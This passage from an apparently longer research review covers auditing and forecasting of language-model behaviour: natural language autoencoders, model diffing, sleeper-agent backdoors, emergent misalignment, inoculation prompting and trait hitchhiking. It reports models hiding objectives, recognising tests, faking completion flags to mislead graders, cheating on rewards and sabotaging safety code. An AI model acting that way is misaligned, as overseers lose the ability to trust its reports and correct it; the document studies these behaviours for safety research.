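### When a tool works but the agent still misses the flaw

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined each tool's output without an agent. They found that a tool can produce good evidence of a flaw without making the agent any more likely to find it, which they call a tool-to-agent gap.

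One model passed off hardcoded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were a strong clue to the flaw, but the agents investigating the model asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misbehavior they did not engage in, and the agents wasted effort on these false leads.

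Black-box tools had the same problem. Agents left plain text completion unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Petri's summaries of one model directly described its steadily growing enthusiasm, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them.

White-box tools did help in some cases. Some models opposed AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. In one group of runs, the agent found this flaw once in 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. It found the flaw 15 times by prefilling with a helper, so white-box tools were useful here but not necessary. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. When that model had to write the user's messages,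 it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

AuditBench is better evidence about what a modest agent can do with these tools than about how much the tools could reveal. Its investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one might notice what a list of programming features implies. The helper model result is also relevant to funders, because better engineering alone raised success by as much as 23 points, more than any advance in reading activations did in this test.

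### How a natural language autoencoder works

Investigators have to interpret the output of a sparse autoencoder, which AuditBench's agents often failed to do. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead describe activations in ordinary English. AuditBench did not test them because they came out a few months after it, in May 2026. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

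1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in its prompt in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads z without seeing h and computes its own version of the activation, R(z).
4. The training algorithm measures the rebuilding error, ‖h − R(z)‖², and adjusts both copies to reduce it.

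The algorithm can adjust the reconstructor directly to move R(z) closer to h. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so it trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning instead, giving a higher reward to descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average rebuilding error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

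A score of 0 means the descriptions are useless for rebuilding activations, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The rebuilding error can be low even when z is unreadable. In early experiments, some verbalizers' text became garbled while their scores improved. To prevent this, the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then train both copies on these guesses before the main training starts. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4 and determines the style of everything the verbalizer writes later.

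### What NLAs found in audits

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the organism that exploits reward models. They used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it did not know about the original game. Agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

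An audit that misses the motive six times out of seven gives little protection by itself. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would have about a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once, but someone would still have to recognize which report was correct.

The test was also somewhat easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific habits but not the motive. An auditor who doesn't know the answer would not know which layer to choose. This particular organism could also be audited more simply, because agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately.

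The method has been more useful for finding evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random points in the model's responses and flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. They flagged 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% from a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary user conversations.

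The low rate in real conversations is an important control because it makes false alarms an unlikely explanation for the results. A transcript was flagged if any one of 50 descriptions applied, so an error rate of just one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The researchers also rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them.

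A rate of 26% doesn't mean the model recognized exactly 26% of the problems as tests. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because 50 points cover only a small part of a long response. The figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating r, the share of tests a model recognizes. A developer would need r to correct a failure rate.

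### Invented explanations

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. While Claude was completing a couplet about a rabbit, one description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors did not become less common with training. The descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighboring tokens.

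Investigators can check what a natural language autoencoder (NLA) claims about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check on its claims about what the model was thinking. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that those claims are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which the NLA's two copies of a small Qwen model were trained on entirely implausible guesses instead of Claude's plausible ones. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

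A description can be wrong and still allow accurate reconstruction, because the reconstructor only needs descriptions that vary consistently with the activation. If the verbalizer wrote "banana" whenever the activation represented France, the reconstructor could learn to map "banana" back to that activation. Ordinary NLAs start from sensible guesses, so their mistakes are likely to sound sensible too. An investigator should therefore give little weight to how plausible a description sounds.

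There is good evidence that the descriptions also contain real information about activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a verbalizer was merely rewriting the text that the model had read. It used organisms trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. When three organisms built from the same model with different secret words read identical text, the same verbalizer gave three different answers, so the differences must have come from the activations. In a related test, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) put into words the difference between each organism's activations and those of its original model. This recovered the secret word for most organisms.

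Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behavior. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when steering with a random direction. But the original behavior was fragile and did not reappear in the public version of the model.

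Longer training does not reliably fix invented claims or omissions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that some auditing skills peaked early, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. They greatly reduced false claims by having another language model reward true statements and penalize false ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. But the reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text, so claims about the model's reasoning might still be wrong.

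Their tests suggest a limit on what NLAs can explain. In one, the model answered a question wrongly after a misleading hint, and a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the hint had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the improvements to the method helped. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. An investigator would still have to change the prompt and run the model again to find out.

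Describing every token is also impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agent transcripts are often longer than that. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging helped reveal when a model was inventing facts over several sentences, but it made it harder to find a secret word that was active only briefly.

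### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. Anthropic compares this approach, called model diffing, to the way programmers review a software update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading the million unchanged ones.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap did this with individual neurons, which their companion study had found easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Fine-tuning can change when a neuron fires or what it adds to the network's running total, and an auditor can look for both changes. Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons using the passages that activate them most, an automated description, and a readout from the Jacobian lens.

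Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to model organisms of backdoors (behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger), emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning (picking up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to it). The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors without labeled examples or a trained dictionary. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If this holds generally, auditors could label a model's neurons once and use the labels for many fine-tuned versions.

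The method needs a suitable earlier version of the model to compare against. A developer has one for every stage of training, but someone who downloads a modified model may not. The comparison is easiest when fine-tuning was short and had a single purpose, as with these model organisms. After months of reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, many neurons will have changed for harmless reasons, and a hidden objective might account for only a few of the changes. If the objective arose in pretraining, both versions would have it and the comparison would miss it.

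### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

All these games have the same weakness, because a flaw that researchers quickly put into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually in ordinary training. The dispute goes back at least to 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that persisted through safety training. Anthropic then reported that simple probes could detect them. This was encouraging only if the probes detected something that a naturally deceptive model would also have, rather than a side effect of how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

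Later work has given the skeptics more support. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can use the bias to identify the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit. In AuditBench, success also depended heavily on how the flaws were planted. Every group had the same 14 flaws, but average success ranged from 51.3% in the easiest group to 22.2% in the hardest.

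The sleeper-agent probe is also less useful for control than for detection. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the same six questions as Anthropic's probe and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor does not know the trigger. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's result, since a probe can detect misbehavior without finding its cause.

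Defenders of tests with planted flaws can point out that the same tools have found problems nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden programming shortcut and added a flag stating that it hadn't, and the NLA described the flag as a way to mislead a grader. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

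These cases are good evidence that the tools also work on flaws that nobody planted. We can't calculate a success rate from them, because nobody knows how many natural flaws the tools missed. In the first two, investigators also started from behavior that already looked strange. The Opus 4.8 case is closer to finding something hidden, though it revealed a line of reasoning rather than a lasting objective.

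Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, whereas ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. A natural flaw might be more diffuse inside the network but more visible in conversation. In that case, testing on planted flaws would make white-box tools look better than they are and black-box tools look worse. But text completion works well on document-trained models, which makes black-box tools look better, so it isn't clear which program the games favor overall.

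For now, a failure in these games is usually more informative than a success. A tool that can't find a flaw that left strong traces probably won't find one that left weak traces, but a tool that succeeds may still fail on models trained in other ways. Developers could improve the evidence by testing investigators on flaws that arose by accident. When a company finds and confirms one, it could keep a copy of the model from before the repair and give it to investigators who haven't heard about the problem. This would be the first measure of success on accidental flaws, though it would cover only flaws that somebody had already found.

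## Predicting what a round of training will do

An auditor examines a model after its developer has paid to train it and can only repair the result. A forecast made before training would be more useful. It would also test understanding better than an explanation after the fact, because a researcher who knows the outcome can nearly always find an explanation that fits.

A forecast has to be made before the training run, name a behavior, and be falsifiable. Emergent misalignment is a hard test for both research programs because the resulting behavior is so unlike the training data.

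### Broad misalignment from narrow data

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole it didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and told users that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

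The controls narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code was not enough to produce the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also stayed aligned if the user in the training examples asked for it and explained that it was for a computer security class. This code was just as bad as the code that produced the effect, so the difference had to lie in what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

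Other groups soon found the effect with other data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 9. About 45% of the answers scored below 3. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or roughly 300, produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set, while training on 1% produced little. All the models they tested, from three developers, became misaligned.

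Behavioral researchers did not predict any of this. Betley's group found the effect by accident, and researchers it surveyed before publication found the results surprising. Since then, it has been fairly safe to predict that training on narrow harmful data will cause some broad misalignment. Predicting how much is harder, because the rate depends on the data, the model and the questions.

### Inside the misaligned models

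In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an internal cause of the misalignment by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data. In ordinary text, the feature most closely tied to misalignment activated on the words of morally dubious characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a character the model had learned to imitate in pretraining. Paulo and colleagues note that suppression did not completely eliminate the misalignment.

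Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* whether different fine-tuned models go wrong in the same way. They computed the direction between one misaligned model's average activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Removing that direction also greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on different bad advice and with larger changes to the weights.

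The change to the network can be very small. If W is a table of weights in one layer, a rank-one adapter replaces it with

W + abᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers. The layer now measures how far an activation points along b and adds that multiple of a to its output. One such adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment.

That leaves the question of why training finds the general solution at all, when a model could give bad medical advice and behave well everywhere else. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues showed that the narrow solution exists by adding a penalty to the training loss:

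loss = (loss on the bad advice) + β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The researchers penalized this divergence on prompts outside the narrow subject. With a large enough penalty weight, β, the model learned to give bad advice only on that subject.

The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a given size of change to the weights, and it held up better under random changes to the weights. This makes sense if the narrow solution has to recognize the subject before misbehaving, a step the general one can skip. Training without the penalty therefore finds the general solution.

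Behavioral experiments fit this account. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes 29 schedules for varying the size of the training steps, none of which improved broad alignment without raising the training loss. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compares seven methods for preventing such side effects. A simple KL penalty beat more sophisticated methods, but there was a consistent trade-off between what the model learned and how aligned it remained.

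All three internal studies explained an effect that behavioral researchers had already found. They also made predictions that could have failed, such as that a direction from one model would work in another, but only about models that had already been trained. The efficiency claim comes closest to a forecast because it is about which solution training will produce, but Soligo and colleagues had to train both kinds of model to compare them. Wang and colleagues found that in some models their feature was already more active before the standard questions drew any misaligned answers, so it might serve as an early warning once a training run is under way.

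### The persona selection model

Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, connects the behavioral and internal findings. According to this theory, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example then counts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the theory as being about high-level features between the model's input and the features that select individual tokens. Researchers can describe a persona by its behavior and look for it in the model's activations.

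The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. For two personas, A and B,

odds of A to B after an example = odds before × P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a malicious programmer rather than a helpful assistant start at 1 to 10,000, and that the malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as the assistant to slip a security hole into someone's code. After four examples of such code, the odds are 20⁴/10,000, or 16 to 1 in favor of the malicious programmer. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. This matches the result of Betley's control.

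The theory also covers cases unrelated to harm. In a later experiment by Betley's group, models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they were living in it.

If the theory is right, developers should be able to change the outcome of fine-tuning by changing the odds beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the spec in the documents. Forecasters therefore need to know about this earlier training as well as the fine-tuning data. Documents about AI in general may matter too. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*,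 Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic documents about AI misalignment made models misbehave more, and that documents about aligned AI might have the opposite effect.

The calculation with odds looks more precise than the theory is. Nobody has listed a model's personas or measured how likely each one is to write a given answer. Insecure code might come from a malicious expert or a careless beginner, and the two would generalize very differently. Choosing the malicious expert after seeing the results is not a forecast. Networks also learn in small steps, so they don't switch character after four examples. Even 59 examples of bad career advice had little effect on the OLMo model, and thousands still left more than half of its answers above the threshold for misalignment.

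### Inoculation prompting and reward hacking

Betley's classroom control suggested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which two groups proposed in 2025. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, and leave it out when people use the model. If the model writes insecure code because the prompt asks for it, the example is weak evidence about the model's character. The prediction behind this method came from behavioral research. Researchers saw that a stated purpose prevented the side effect in one experiment, expected the same elsewhere, and were largely right.

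In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat under realistic conditions. They gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. As the model learned to cheat, it also scored worse on all their tests of misalignment. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training fixed its behavior in chat-like tests, but misalignment remained in agentic ones.

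They then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model cheated as much as before, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This fits the view that the misalignment comes from what cheating implies when it is forbidden, and it is hard to explain if cheating itself causes the misalignment.

But reward hacking does not always make models broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned a wide range of cheating strategies and used some of them in new environments. It showed almost no other misalignment, whether researchers asked it about itself or tested its behavior. They trained it with reinforcement learning alone, so the information about cheating that Anthropic supplied in the earlier experiment may have contributed to that result. The experiments also differ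 in other ways, and nobody knows which difference matters most.

Inoculation also prevents less misalignment than the first tests suggested. In a 2026 interview summarized by Qureshi, Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, described later experiments in which several remedies made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests. But the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training context. One model trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for other food behaved well in general, but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even one unrelated to cooking.

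A developer who predicts that a remedy will work therefore has to say in which contexts. Average scores are a poor guide. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which reinforcement learning also taught models shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in test-like situations, while their normal performance sometimes held steady or improved. After any fine-tuning on risky data, the obvious precaution is to test the model with prompts that share some incidental detail with that data.

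### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a careful reader of the training data can miss what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on what remained. The student named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The same method could also transmit misalignment.

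Some mathematics explains how this can happen. Let θ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let the teacher's special training add a small change d. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian for changes in the weights rather than the activations. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

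u = ηJᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved toward the teacher, take the dot product of the two changes:

u · d = η‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds for any input, whether numbers or sentences about owls.

The argument depends on both models starting from the same weights, which suggests that the trait should not pass between unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues generally found that it didn't. Transmission did work between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which shared a starting point. This forecasting rule is unusual because it requires neither interpreting the activations nor reading the text. However, it doesn't predict how large the effect will be after thousands of steps or guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

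### Training on beneficial traits

Good behavior, like bad behavior, might spread beyond the training data. In June 2026, OpenAI reported training a model with reinforcement learning that included a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as honesty, concern for human welfare, and openness to correction. The training situations came from fields such as health, education and law, and each put a trait under pressure, for instance through a conflicting incentive. OpenAI found that the model outperformed one trained with the same amount of compute on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks.

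The result is less surprising than Betley's, because training on honesty is closer to an honesty benchmark than insecure code is to a question about enslaving humanity. Still, it is what one would expect from the persona selection model, and it gives developers an option besides removing bad data.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate the finding with their own data because OpenAI's was not public. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, for 100 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in fields outside the training data and on alignment benchmarks, and it better resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. Whatever the reason, the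 size of the effect in GPT-OSS-20B was a poor predictor of its size in the newer models.

### Why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common

Until recently, arguments about what reinforcement learning would do to a model were mostly qualitative. On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The hope is that developers who can identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait can remove that pressure instead of training against the trait.

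A separate group at Cambridge had answered a closely related question a month earlier with an equation from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each response a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it is flattering and 0 if it isn't. The trait level T is the average score. Let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

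change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more likely. E is an average over the old model's responses, and Δs is any change in a given response's score. Δs is zero for a trait that people can judge from the text, because a flattering sentence stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so the last term matters only for traits measured inside the network. Biologists call the equation the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes the average trait in a population.

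A small invented example shows how a trait can spread without earning any reward. Suppose a developer rewards only correct answers, and the model's responses start out like this:

| Response | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |

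Flattery rises from 40% to 42%, although the reward doesn't depend on it. The covariance gives the same result. The average of ω × s is 0.42, and subtracting the average of ω (1) times the average of s (0.40) leaves 0.02, the two-point rise. If half the flattering responses had been wrong, flattery would have stayed at 40%. If training continues until every answer is correct, and the mix among correct answers doesn't change, flattery will end up at 60%.

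Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They first checked the equation in a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and answer, where they could calculate everything exactly. Then they trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a user's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they asked 512 questions with different wrong suggestions and counted how often a suggestion pulled the model toward it. Over 100 training steps, the total change estimated from the equation closely followed the measured change.

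That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The equation follows from the definitions, so it can't be false, and the experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from a limited number of samples. More importantly, ω compares the model before and after the step, so nobody can calculate it until the step is over. The equation can therefore account for a change afterward but can't predict it.

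In an idealized case it can become a forecast. Suppose each response gains probability in proportion to its advantage A, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so that ω = 1 + ηA. Then

change in T = η × Cov(A, s)

A developer can measure this covariance before training by sampling responses and scoring each for both reward and flattery. In the example, A is 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, the covariance is 0.1, and a step size η of 0.2 again gives 2 percentage points. This check would take little compute, and it needs no access to activations.

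The idealization leaves out the hardest part, which is that all responses in a real network share the same weights, so rewarding answers about arithmetic also changes answers about politics. The covariance on arithmetic prompts doesn't predict those changes, and emergent misalignment consists of changes of this kind. A trait that never appears in the samples has a covariance of zero, even if training will eventually produce it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* starts from a similar point, that rewards can act only on what the model tries.

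*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward, with behaviors that earn reward without such reasoning. It suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about reward could help in every environment, while a habit that works in one is useless in most others. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough. Developers could test this on small models by varying the number of training environments. If it holds for large models, the growing variety of reinforcement learning tasks is a reason for concern.

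### A direct comparison of forecasting methods

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested forecasts on a larger scale than work on emergent misalignment has. They asked how training a model to follow one value changes how far it follows others. This matters in practice because even training for a good value can have bad side effects. For example, training for empathy can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

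They drew 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using two training methods. They then tested each model on scenarios where two values recommended different actions. If a is the original model's score on some other value and a′ the score after training, the effect G is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it fell

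A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%, so G is 0.5. A model that falls from 60% to 30% has lost half its original score, so G is −0.5.

The forecasts had to come from the original model. For each value, that model wrote some responses that supported it and others that opposed it. One method computed a direction, called a persona vector, from the average activations for the two groups. If two values had similar directions, the forecast was that training on one would also promote the other. A simpler method compared only written descriptions of the values.

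Forecasts based on the descriptions were nearly useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual effects. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. Comparing the text of the example responses worked better than using the descriptions but worse than using the activations. No method based on similarity could have reached 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect courage differently than training on courage affects honesty. The researchers estimated that the highest possible correlation for such a method was 0.89.

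This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model helps with forecasting. Still, a correlation of 0.45 means the forecast accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks (0.45² ≈ 0.2). That could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but it wouldn't justify skipping the tests. The five methods also didn't include the most natural behavioral alternative, which is to train a small model on the same data and see what happens.

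### How far a forecast can go

Both programs face limits that they can't remove without making assumptions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues point out in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. In the extreme case, where any behavior on new inputs were compatible with good behavior in training, a developer would learn nothing about new inputs from the training results. In Gao and Wolitzky's formal model (2026), the value of generalization also vanishes under some worst-case assumptions.

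Real training seems far from the worst case. Models from different developers go wrong in similar ways after training on the same bad advice, and Soligo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues also found that different models organize values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models in the pattern of similarities among their persona vectors. A forecaster has to rely on such regularities, but they are known only from experiments and could fail for a new kind of model or training.

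For ordinary fine-tuning, the most dependable method today is probably a pilot run, in which a developer trains a copy of the model on a sample of the data and tests it widely before the full run. A few hundred examples were enough to reveal the effect of bad career advice. The copy should start from the same weights, or subliminal effects may not show up. Reinforcement learning is harder to pilot, because a model may discover a way to cheat only late in a long run. Stages of training also interact. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined how an agent's history shapes its goals, using more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments. Results on that scale could show which shortcuts in piloting are safe.

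White-box methods can supplement a pilot by helping researchers choose what to test for and detect a change before it appears in the model's answers. Neither white-box nor behavioral methods have yet forecast a phenomenon as unexpected as emergent misalignment.

Developers could test which research program forecasts better with little extra work, since they already fine-tune models often. Before each run, they could give both groups the data and the starting model and ask for the probability that each of a list of behaviors will become more common. A standard penalty for a forecast p is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives broad misalignment a 10% chance is penalized 0.01 if it doesn't appear and 0.81 if it does. The comparison should include a baseline that always predicts the average rate from past runs, because most runs probably cause no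 dramatic side effects and anyone can look skilled by predicting that nothing will happen.

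## Tracing a behavior to the training data

Developers more often need to trace a behavior back to the training data than to predict behavior from the data. When a model misbehaves, they want to know which training examples are responsible so that they can remove or rewrite those and keep the rest.

The most direct test is to leave one example out, train the model again and see what changes. Doing this for each example would take 5,900 training runs even for the small bad-advice dataset from the work on emergent misalignment. An influence function estimates the same effect without retraining. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

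### Deriving the influence function

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights, and let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on training example z, which is high when the model predicts z badly. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimize L(θ), the average loss over all N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimizes

L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

The best weights shift by some small amount Δ. At a minimum the gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight, written ∇) is zero. The gradient of L was zero at θ*, so after the shift it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L at θ*. The extra term contributes ε∇ℓ(z, θ*). The two must cancel:

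HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z, θ*) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Finally, let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behavior, such as the probability of a certain harmful answer. A small shift Δ changes φ by the dot product ∇φ(θ*)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the change in φ per unit of extra weight on z:

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

If the influence is positive, giving z more weight increases the behavior. Leaving z out corresponds to ε = −1/N, because each example starts with a weight of 1/N in the average.

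The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. In some directions, the average loss rises steeply when the weights move, because many other examples depend on them. H is large in those directions, so H⁻¹ shrinks the effect of z's gradient. In flat directions, the other examples hardly constrain the weights, so the same gradient moves them a long way.

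### Four numbers and their mean

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on each number z is ½(z − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 4. The behavior φ is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the average loss is also 1. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is θ − z = −6, so the influence of the 10 is −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. Leaving out the 10 means ε = −¼, which gives a predicted change of −¼ × 6 = −1.5. The formula predicts a new mean of 2.5, but refitting on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

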